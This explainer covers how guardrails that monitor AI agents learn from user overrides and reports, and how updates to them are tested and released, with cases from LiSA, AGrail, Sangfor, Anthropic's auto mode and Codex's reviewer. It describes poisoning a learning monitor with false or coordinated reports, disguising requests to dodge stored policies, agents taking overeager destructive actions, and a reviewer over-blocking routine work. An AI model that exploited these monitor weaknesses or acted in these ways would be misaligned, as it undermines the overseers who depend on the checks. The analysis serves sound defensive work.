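Each day, the guardrail allows or refuses a stream of actions. At the end of the day, a larger model reads the cases the guardrail got wrong, with the corrected labels, and writes at most three general policies. One policy from the experiments allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose nothing protected. The software then merges policies that mean nearly the same thing.

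A general policy will be wrong for some of the cases it covers, so the software groups similar past reports and looks for groups that contain both allowed and refused cases. For each of these groups, it writes two narrow rules that list what differed between the allowed cases and the refused ones. One group concerned telling other people about a talk that a man named Ben had attended. Mentioning the talk was usually appropriate if it was a public lecture and inappropriate if a fringe group with radical beliefs had held it.

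For each new action, the guardrail receives up to two narrow rules, two general policies and five past cases on similar subjects. It must check whether each rule or policy applies before it decides. If the search finds no usable rule or policy, the guardrail decides as it would have before any learning.

### How much evidence a policy needs

For each general policy, LiSA counts the reports whose corrected label agrees with the policy (support, s) and the reports whose corrected label disagrees (contradiction, c). The success rate alone doesn't distinguish a policy with one supporting report from a policy with 100 when neither has contradictions, because both have a perfect record.

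Kim and colleagues treat the policy's true accuracy, θ, as unknown. Before any reports arrive, they consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the reports, the probabilities follow a curve called a beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The curve gets narrower as reports accumulate. LiSA's confidence in a policy is the 5% quantile of this curve, which is the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. If there are no contradictions, this simplifies to

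confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

One supporting report gives a policy a confidence of 0.22, and ten give it 0.76. The guardrail receives a policy only if its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.55 by default. To reach that, a policy needs five supporting reports if there are no contradictions, seven if there is one, and about 15 if there are five.

The narrow rules don't have to pass this test, because the test would suppress most warnings about borderline cases. One false report and one honest report about similar cases are therefore enough to create a narrow rule that favours the false report, although the guardrail also receives the opposite rule and the counts behind both.

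An operator can set a higher threshold for policies that allow actions than for policies that refuse them. If misses do 100 times as much harm as wrong blocks, as in the earlier example, the threshold for allowing should be about 0.99. A policy reaches that after 298 supporting reports and no contradicting ones, which is about the number of independent reviews needed in that example. The default of 0.55 only requires good evidence that a policy is right slightly more often than it is wrong. Kim and colleagues call this default a starting point and say they haven't shown that separate thresholds control the balance between the two kinds of error.

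The counts can also overstate the evidence. When LiSA writes a policy, it counts every report from that day as evidence for or against it, whatever the report was about. Suppose nine reports arrive in a day and eight call for allowing something. Each new permissive policy starts with eight supports and one contradiction, even if only one report concerned its subject. That gives the policy a confidence of 0.61, so it takes effect the next day.

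When the software merges similar policies, it adds their counts, so it can count one report several times. The policy on public information ended up with 170 supports and two contradictions. Each privacy simulation had only 500 cases, and the guardrail got a minority of them wrong, so the software probably counted some reports more than once.

### Results in simulation

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. The cases in PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ are about whether it is appropriate to share a piece of personal information, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests to agents. The privacy simulations ran for ten days with 50 cases a day, and the AgentHarm simulation ran for five days with 60 cases a day. After each day, they tested the guardrail on a fixed set of cases from scenarios it had not learned from. They used two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5,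 and repeated each simulation five times with different random choices.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that are correct) and recall (the share of cases needing refusal that the guardrail refuses):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it once for refusals and once for permissions, then averaged the two. A perfect guardrail scores 1.

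The researchers compared LiSA with three other ways of learning from the same reports. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist that the guardrail revises as it works. Synapse stores corrected cases and looks up similar ones. ReasoningBank turns mistakes into general written advice. LiSA scored highest on all three sets of cases with both models. The table shows the average scores with Gemini, including tests in which they flipped some of the reported labels at random.

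| Reported labels | No learning | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% flipped | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% flipped | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

ReasoningBank performed well with correct labels, but its performance dropped the most when some labels were false. It turns reports into general advice, so a false report can affect many later decisions. In Synapse, a false case affects only cases that closely resemble it.

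The ReasoningBank column shows results for a reduced version of that system. The original also learns from successes and from individual steps of long tasks, but Kim and colleagues had no such data, so their version is roughly LiSA without the narrow rules and the confidence test.

They also removed parts of LiSA to see what each contributed. With correct labels, removing the narrow rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence test barely changed it. But when 20% of labels were flipped, removing the confidence test lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854, no better than ReasoningBank. Replacing it with a simpler test based on the success rate, s/(s + c), gave 0.883.

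The guardrail's performance also depends on the model that writes the policies. When the researchers replaced that model with the small one that ran the guardrail, the score with correct labels fell to 0.915. An operator can afford a better model for this step because it runs only when reports come in and uses about 2,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per report.

### What the simulations leave out

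In the simulations, LiSA received a report on every case it got wrong, including every miss. Real users seldom notice misses, so a permissive policy would receive much support and hardly any contradictions. In the drift example, where 5% of the blocked actions were dangerous, a policy allowing the blocked actions would receive 373 supports from four weeks of overrides. If users who accept a block send no report, the policy would have no contradictions and its confidence would be 0.992, above even the strict threshold of 0.99, although it is wrong 5% of the time.

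The false labels were also random and independent, which makes long runs of them unlikely. At a flip rate of 20%, five reports about a dangerous action would all be wrong only about one time in 3,000. If users override 60% of correct blocks, as in the running example, five correct blocks in a row would all be overridden about one time in 13.

The beta rule also cannot detect coordinated reports. Ten false reports from one person with ten accounts raise a policy's confidence to 0.76, just as ten honest reports would. The calculation is sound only if s and c count independent verdicts on a representative sample of cases, and overrides do not meet that condition.

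The averaged F1 score weights false alarms and missed threats equally. A guardrail that is a little too strict and one that misses a lot could both score 0.917, and an operator would need to know which one they have.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their study had no live users and used only English cases. They also warn that real reports may arrive late, depend on each other or be wrong in a consistent way. Their mathematical guarantee covers the accuracy of a single policy given its counts, not the guardrail as a whole. The results are good evidence that a confidence test protects written policies from scattered mistakes, but they don't show that a monitor could safely learn from its users.

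### A checklist that the guardrail revises itself

AGrail originally learned without user reports. It uses two copies of the same language model and a store of safety checks. When an agent proposes an action, AGrail looks up the checks it used for similar actions. One copy of the model, called the Analyzer, rewrites these checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones. The other, called the Executor, works through the list and can run a tool where reasoning isn't enough. For example, before the agent moves a file, a tool can check whether the move would overwrite an existing file. The Executor can also delete checks that seem redundant, wrong or too strict. AGrail then saves the revised list for the next similar action.

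In tests on an agent that operated a computer, Luo and colleagues found that AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every prompt injection and let through 5% or less of two other kinds of attack. It blocked 4.4% of harmless actions, whereas the same model given only an instruction to look for risks blocked half of them. AGrail did worse on the web, where 28% of attacks succeeded in one test with malicious code hidden in web pages.

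On a test of safety rules for web agents, accuracy rose from 95.6% without the saved checks to 99.1% when AGrail kept revising them. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained more, from 67.9% to 84.1%, but *AGrail* also reports that its results depended heavily on the order in which the cases arrived.

Because this loop uses no verdicts from users, false reports can't corrupt it. But nobody corrects the Executor if it deletes a needed check. It also can't learn that one company forbids something most companies allow, unless an administrator writes that rule into its instructions. When Kim and colleagues gave AGrail user reports to learn from, it improved less than the other methods.

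### Permissions learned from users and from logs

Other researchers have tried to predict what a user would permit so that the agent can ask less often. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents in which users often had to choose between tedious manual approvals and decisions by a language model that they could hardly inspect or control.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 200 people in the United States, who imagined training a future assistant and decided whether it could share certain data with certain tools. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. The researchers then built a system that predicts a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of people who answered similarly.

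The system correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 "always" and "never" answers. It would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had answered "never". About 69% of the answers were "always", so a program that shared everything would have scored about 69%. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the system scored only 66.9%. It reached 94.4% when it could skip low-confidence cases, but it then decided only about a quarter of all cases.

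Accuracy here means agreement with the user, and users were often wrong about what a task required. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and a perfect predictor of their choices would repeat that mistake.

Users who choose "Always Allow" may not be expressing a lasting preference. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use it simply to get rid of prompts. The system tested in the paper limits each such permission to a specific boundary instead of allowing the whole tool, so a careless click permits less.

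It is also unclear how well one user's choices predict another's. Wu and colleagues found that participants often agreed, yet adding other people's answers raised accuracy only from 84.4% to 85.1%. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses the same survey and emphasises how much answers vary between people and situations, which is an argument for predicting each user's choices separately. *Hedwig* (2026) does this for coding agents, using a developer's past interactions to decide when the agent should stop and ask. It keeps firm limits separate from softer preferences so that software can enforce the limits regardless of the model's output.

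A system can also learn permissions from logs, without asking anyone. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded two agent applications during a trial period that they assumed was free of harmful activity. From 60 runs of each application, their software learned which tools the agent used, in what order and with what kinds of input. It then blocked anything that didn't fit those patterns.

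On new runs, the method caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected eight of 80 harmless requests. With only 20 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the test violations were crude, such as an email address with two @ signs. The method avoids the problems with overrides, but it treats anything that happens during the trial period as permitted, including any bad habit of the agent that nobody noticed. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but neither would remove a common bad habit.

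### Written policies compared with retrained weights

Kim and colleagues argue that retraining a guardrail is often impractical when reports are scarce, but they didn't compare LiSA with a retrained guardrail. The best evidence on retraining comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its guardrail since April 2026. Sangfor's guardrail screens messages to and from language models, not agents' actions, so its scores aren't comparable with LiSA's.

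When Sangfor's security staff confirm a new kind of attack or harmful content, language models turn 30 or more examples of it into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Software keeps the most useful ones and trains a fresh copy of a small model on everything collected so far. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by itself. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation instead of letting the process start automatically because it makes the system harder to poison.

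The most obvious advantage of written policies is that an operator can check them by reading them before they take effect, which isn't possible with the numbers in a retrained model. But this only helps if somebody reads the rules closely. Abaev and colleagues print a rule that is supposed to limit an agent to text files in two folders. The last part of its search pattern matches any text file whose path contains no spaces, so the rule hardly limits the agent.

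Written policies are also easier to adapt to each customer. LiSA could keep a separate set for every company while they all share one model. Uber chose written policies for *Persona Guardrail* partly because a classifier it had trained on examples performed worse on agents that were not in its training data. In one test, its engineers reviewed the mistakes and reworded the list of permitted requests once. The guardrail then caught 93.5% of requests outside an agent's purpose, up from 83.3%, and still wrongly blocked only about 4% of legitimate messages. The same list had determined the correct answers in the test, which probably made the result look better than it should.

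Retraining can change decisions that have nothing to do with the reports. Sangfor's first update trained the model to recognise harmful requests written in classical Chinese. Its F1 score on misinformation about physical dangers, which it hadn't yet been trained on, also rose from 61 to 71 out of 100. After the next update, which covered misinformation about territory, its score on a published attack that disguises requests as mathematical logic fell from 78 to 71. Sangfor's release test covers only the new threat and earlier ones, so it wouldn't have caught that drop. A later update fixed the weakness.

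This wider effect can also be useful. A stored policy applies only when the software matches a new case to a similar old one, so an attacker can avoid it by disguising a familiar request. Ming and colleagues give this as a reason to retrain.

Sangfor can undo a bad update by going back to the previous version of the model, since each version starts from the same base. But to remove the influence of a false report from several updates ago, it would have to find the training examples that came from that report and retrain the model.

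A policy deleted from LiSA could come back the next day, because the software keeps the original drafts of its policies and rebuilds the policies from them after each day of reports. So although LiSA's policies look easier to remove, the operator also has to delete the drafts and the false report behind them. That report is hard to find because LiSA links each draft to all the reports that arrived on the same day.

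## Checking reports and testing an update before release

False reports are hard to remove once a monitor has learned from them, so it is better to catch them beforehand. A careful path from a user's report to a changed monitor has nine steps:

1. Record the blocked action and its context.
2. Ask the user why they overrode the block.
3. Have someone else judge the case without seeing what the user chose.
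4. Find the narrowest change that would fix the fault.
5. Draft that change and nothing else.
6. Test it on fixed cases and on past sessions.
7. Run it silently beside the current monitor.
8. Release it to a few users, then to more.
9. Keep the old version ready to return.

Anthropic and OpenAI have described parts of this path for their own monitors. Much of the rest comes down to arithmetic.

### Recording the block and asking about the override

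The record has to include the exact command, the user's earlier messages, the state of the files and the version of the monitor. If it includes only the command, a push to a private repository looks the same as a push to a public one.

The log also has to show whether a denial came from the reviewer's judgement or from a failed review. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's reviewer, Guardian, returns a risk score, a risk level and a written rationale, but that Codex also denies an action when the review times out. A user who overrides a denial caused by a timeout isn't disagreeing with a verdict, so the operator shouldn't count that override as evidence of a false positive.

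The question to the user should be short, with options such as "the monitor misunderstood the action" and "it's risky, but I want it". The second answer is stronger evidence because the user is admitting that the monitor had a reason to block the action. Users who choose the first may be mistaken, just as the intensive care doctors were when they called accurate drug interaction warnings inaccurate. The answers can help the operator sort cases for review, but they shouldn't be used as labels.

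### Judging a case without the user's choice

A reviewer who knows that a senior engineer allowed an action will probably be inclined to call it safe. The operator should therefore hide the override and the user's explanation for it from the reviewer. The reviewer still needs the user's instructions from before the block, because those instructions determine what the agent was authorised to do.

If the review queue contains only overrides, reviewers can infer that the user overrode each block even when that information is hidden. The operator therefore has to mix in blocks that users accepted and some actions that the monitor allowed.

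Knowing the outcome can also mislead a reviewer. A reckless deletion may look fine because a backup happened to exist. The reviewer can give a verdict before learning what happened, and the log can keep both that verdict and any later revision.

A single choice between "safe" and "dangerous" also mixes up how harmful an action is with whether the user permitted it. Anthropic had a model re-grade flagged Claude Code sessions on two separate scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, where 0 was a fully reversible change to the local workspace, 7 was harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An unrequested deletion of a customer database would score high on severity and low on explicit request.

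### Who can judge, and how they err

Security staff know what an attack looks like, but they may not know the project, so they can mistake one of its unusual routines for a threat. They also tend to be strict because they take the blame for missed attacks.

Trained raters cost less and can follow a written guide consistently. They are likely to misjudge cases the guide doesn't cover and disguised actions that only a specialist would recognise. Since most of their cases will be harmless, they may also start approving by habit, as users do.

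Another model can read every case, but it may repeat one mistake across thousands of them. If it resembles the monitor and is given the same information, it will probably make the same mistakes as the monitor. A stronger model should help somewhat. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and user intent. OpenAI ran its reviewer on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. An operator can use a slower model for adjudication because nobody is waiting for the answer.

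Whoever judges the cases also needs testing. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish what share of their synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers and what share of those the reviewers escalate. If 90% of dangerous cases reach a reviewer and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the whole process catches 72%. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published how often its internal monitors flag such cases, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person.

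An operator can estimate its reviewers' error rates by planting cases with known answers in their queue. It needs a fairly large number of planted cases for the estimate to be precise. If a reviewer wrongly clears five of 50 planted dangerous cases, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

### The cost of reviewing 5,285 overrides

Suppose the million actions in the running example are one week's traffic, so the operator receives 5,285 overrides a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 440 hours, or 11 people working full time.

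Reviewers can save time by checking every severe case and a random 300 of the others. Software can pick out the severe cases by what the action does, such as deleting something permanently or sending data outside the company. If 200 of the week's overrides are severe, the reviewers check 500 cases, which takes about 42 hours.

Now suppose 30 of the 300 sampled overrides prove wrong, meaning that the monitor was right to block the action. The estimate for all the non-severe overrides is 10%, and its 95% margin of error is

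1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.034

The true share is therefore probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. Each sampled case represents about 17 of the 5,085 non-severe overrides, so the 30 wrong ones represent about 509. If the reviewers also find 40 wrong overrides among the severe cases, the estimated total is 549, close to the true figure of 540 in the running example.

A larger sample improves the estimate slowly. Halving the margin of error to 1.7 points takes 1,200 reviews, and reducing it to one point would take about 3,460, which is most of the overrides.

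The margin of error doesn't include reviewers' mistakes. If 10% of actions are dangerous, and reviewers recognise only 80% of those and mistake 5% of the safe ones for dangerous, their estimate will be 12.5% on average, however many cases they review.

The sample also provides little evidence about any one type of action. If the 300 reviews are spread evenly over 20 types, each type gets 15. Even if all 15 actions of one type are safe, up to 18% of that type could still be dangerous. Fifteen reviews are enough to choose which type to examine next, but far too few to justify allowing that type.

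### The narrowest change that fixes the fault

After an independent reviewer confirms a false positive, the operator has to find out why it happened. If the monitor had no record that a server belonged to the user's company, the company can list the server as trusted. If the cause was one team's unusual work, a rule for that team is enough. The operator should change the shared guidance or the model only when the monitor makes the same mistake for unrelated customers.

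Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes a commercial monitor that sorts its suggested changes by scope. Security leaders receive suggestions for the whole organisation, team leads for their teams, and engineers for their own workflows. This limits what one person's complaint can change.

Sometimes a monitor with sound judgement makes a mistake because it lacks a fact. The same push command can be routine in one repository and a leak in another, so training on the command alone could not teach a monitor to tell the two apart. Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted before the push runs.

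The draft update should come with a list, written before any testing, of the cases whose verdicts should change. Any other verdict that changes is a side effect that someone needs to explain.

### What a reference test set can show

A reference test set is a fixed collection of dangerous and safe actions that the operator uses to test every update but never for training. Each entry needs the action, its context and the correct verdict.

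Suppose an updated monitor blocks all n dangerous cases in the set. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect result would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), rounded up to 299

If the monitor catches all of 299 dangerous cases, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. If it misses one, the operator needs 473 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no misses.

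These figures hold only for cases like those tested. Testing a monitor on file deletions doesn't show how it handles uploads, and GovAI warns that synthetic attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones. The test is also hard to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the maximum allowed, would catch all 299 cases only about 22% of the time.

The operator also has to define what counts as a catch. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 96.1% of cases on one benchmark, counting a case as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the session. Under that definition, a session can count as a catch even if the monitor blocks a harmless step and allows the dangerous one.

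Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions and Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic ones, so these monitors cannot yet meet a 1% limit on the miss rate, at least for actions of that kind. It is more practical to test whether the update is worse than the version it would replace. The operator runs both on the same cases and counts the verdicts that differ.

Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous cases and the new one misses 90. The new version may have fixed 30 misses and introduced 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so the operator can't be confident that the update is an improvement. Somebody should also read the 20 new misses.

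### What Anthropic's update gained and lost

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research on the auto mode classifier included a comparison of this kind. In a two-week pilot, Apollo used three collections of synthetic cases, which covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. It shared some of the classifier's misses with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public.On the separate set that Anthropic never saw, the update fixed about half of the old misses and lost about 2% of the old catches. If m is the old miss rate, then

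new miss rate = 0.5m + 0.02(1 − m)

In the running example, the monitor catches 900 dangerous actions and misses 100. Such an update would fix 50 of those misses and introduce 18 new ones, so the miss rate would fall from 10% to 6.8%.

The gain depends on the old version's miss rate. Under the formula, the update would leave a miss rate of about 4% unchanged. If the old version missed only 1% of some kind of action, and the same proportions applied, the update would raise the miss rate to about 2.5%.

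The overall fall in misses from 12% to 7% includes the shared cases, which Anthropic could tune the classifier against, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement extends to new cases. Anthropic doesn't give a false positive rate for the strengthened version. A monitor can catch more simply by blocking more, so without that rate we can't tell whether the improvement came with more false positives.

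### Limits for each kind of harm

An average can hide a serious loss. Suppose a test set contains 600 destructive deletions, 300 data leaks and 100 changes to access permissions.

| | Cases | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| Data leaks | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Permission changes | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 85 |

The overall miss rate falls from 10% to 8.5%, but the new version misses 25% of the permission changes, up from 10%. An operator who checks only the overall rate would release the new version, but a separate limit on the miss rate for each category would stop the release.

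A test's result can depend heavily on which categories it includes. OpenAI reports that Codex's reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three categories, but 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included the others, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The operator should settle such disagreements before the test. If it corrects the expected verdicts only where the new monitor disagreed with them, the score will rise even though the monitor hasn't changed.

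Setting a separate limit for each category requires more test cases. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of eight categories takes 8 × 299, or 2,392, dangerous cases without a miss. Separate limits also make an acceptable update more likely to fail by chance. If each of ten categories has an independent 5% chance of failing through bad luck, at least one will fail in about 40% of tests. The operator can add new cases to the failed category, but shouldn't just rerun the test until it passes.

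The safe cases in the test set should also be divided into categories. If pushes to private repositories are a small part of the set, the overall false positive rate may barely rise when a monitor starts blocking all of them, even though this will stop many people from working.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

A test set becomes less reliable each time the operator uses its results to choose between versions. Suppose an operator drafts 20 versions of a change, each with a true miss rate of 10% for dangerous actions. On 300 test cases, their measured miss rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to miss only about 6.8%. Similar versions make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the best score will still tend to understate that version's true miss rate.

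A test set also becomes less useful as engineers learn what is in it. They read the failures and add a sentence to the monitor's guidance to address them, and eventually the monitor does well on those cases without improving on new ones. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are now less useful as a test for this reason, because the company used them to tune the classifier's first stage.

The usual solution is to keep a development set, which engineers can use as often as they like, and a locked set, which is only for the final decision on a release. The people who run the locked set report whether each category passed, without showing the failed cases. Even these results reveal a little about the locked cases each time, so the operator has to replace some of them regularly. An outside tester can hold the locked set, as Apollo did for Anthropic.

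### Replaying past sessions

The operator can also test an update on records of real sessions. In Watcher, a product sold by Apollo Research, flagged sessions become test cases. Before changing a monitor, the customer can check whether the new version would have caught the problem earlier, redirected the agent or avoided a false positive. Apollo Research gives no figures for how well this works.

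Testing an update on past sessions is attractive because they contain the messy instructions and unusual tools that synthetic cases often lack. But flagged sessions overrepresent problems that have already been noticed, so the operator should add sessions from random audits.

A recording is also reliable only up to the first verdict that the new monitor changes. If the new monitor blocks the agent's fourth command, the agent might not go on to issue the recorded fifth command. Apollo points out that an agent, unlike a human developer, can usually start again from the same state under different rules. Rerunning the agent would show what it does after the new block, but this requires a copy of the original files and services, and the agent may act differently on each run.

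### Running the new monitor silently

In a silent run, the old monitor keeps making the decisions while the new one records what it would have done. This roughly doubles the cost of monitoring while it lasts, but it tests the new version on current traffic without affecting users.

The reviewers can then concentrate on the actions where the two versions disagree. Suppose that over a week the new version would allow 1,200 actions that the old one blocks, and block 300 that the old one allows. The reviewers examine all 300 new blocks and find 20 dangerous actions that the old version missed and users would rarely have reported. A random audit of 300 allowed actions would have found 0.03 dangerous actions on average.

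They also examine a random 300 of the 1,200 newly allowed actions and find three dangerous ones. Each represents four actions in the full set, so the update would add an estimated 12 misses a week. Because the sample contained only three, the true number could be from about 2 to 35. The update probably makes the monitor safer, since it catches 20 more dangerous actions and misses about 12 that were previously blocked, but the operator can't yet rule out that it makes the monitor less safe. Reviewing the other 900 actions would settle the question for that week but take 75 hours.

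A silent run can't show how people and agents would respond to the new verdicts, such as whether agents would retry after a new block or users would override it. It also doesn't reveal dangerous actions that both versions allow.

### Releasing in stages

Companies often try a monitor on their own staff first. OpenAI used Auto-review internally before offering it to customers. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but left it optional for enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review it. Testing an update to an existing monitor on randomly chosen organisations gives a fairer comparison, because employees and early adopters differ from other users.

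Suppose the operator gives the update to a random 1% of its users. These users produce 10,000 actions a week and, under the old version, about 53 overrides. If the update doubles the number of wrong blocks, overrides will rise to around 100 a week, and the operator will notice within days.

A staged release can catch an update that blocks too much, but it is nearly useless for catching one that allows too much. The 10,000 actions include about ten dangerous ones, of which the old version misses one. If the update misses two, and users report 2% of misses, the extra miss each week will produce about one additional report a year. The evidence that an update is safe therefore has to come from the test set, the replays and the silent run.

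### The Codex update of July 2026

A July 2026 update to Codex seems to have made its safety reviewer block safe actions, a kind of error that users notice. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0 gave the Auto-review agent new instructions meant to improve its detection of dangerous operations. The reviewer then treated ordinary pushes to private repositories as data leaks, and blocked routine package publishing and scripts that replace old passwords. OpenAI restored the earlier version on 13 July, four days after the release.

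The reversal is well supported, because Vaughan quotes OpenAI's release note for version 0.144.2, which attributes it to "a prompting regression". Vaughan is the only source for what the reviewer blocked, and calls the false positive rate catastrophic without giving a number. Most of the user complaints in the article are about a different OpenAI system, which screens conversations for signs of cyberattacks.

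Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) also dates the release to 9 July and describes it as an alpha (early test version) promoted to the stable channel. If the alpha already contained the new instructions, early testers either didn't run into the problem or didn't report it in time.

Testing is useful even though, as Vaughan correctly argues, no set of tests can guarantee that a change to a monitor's written instructions makes it better in every respect. A test set that included a few dozen ordinary pushes to private repositories would probably have caught this fault, as would a silent run, because developers push code all day.

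Four days is a fairly quick recovery. If the new instructions had instead made the reviewer allow too many uploads, the update might have stayed in place for months.

### Keeping a way back

OpenAI said in a release note that it restored the reviewer's policy, request format and tool behaviour. A monitor's verdict depends on all of these, so the operator has to save them together as one version, along with any threshold and stored cases. Restoring old instructions but keeping a new request format would create an untested combination.

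The operator should also decide in advance what triggers a return to the old version and who can order it. For example, the engineer on duty might be allowed to order it after one confirmed case of serious harm, without waiting for the team that wrote the update.

Restoring the earlier monitor doesn't undo what agents did while the update was running. After withdrawing an update that was too permissive, the operator can run the restored monitor over every action the faulty version allowed and list the ones it would have blocked. If the update added 12 misses a week and ran for four weeks, the list should contain about 4,800 newly allowed actions, including most of the 48 harmful ones. Reviewers can start with the uploads, because if one leaked a password, its owner can still change it.
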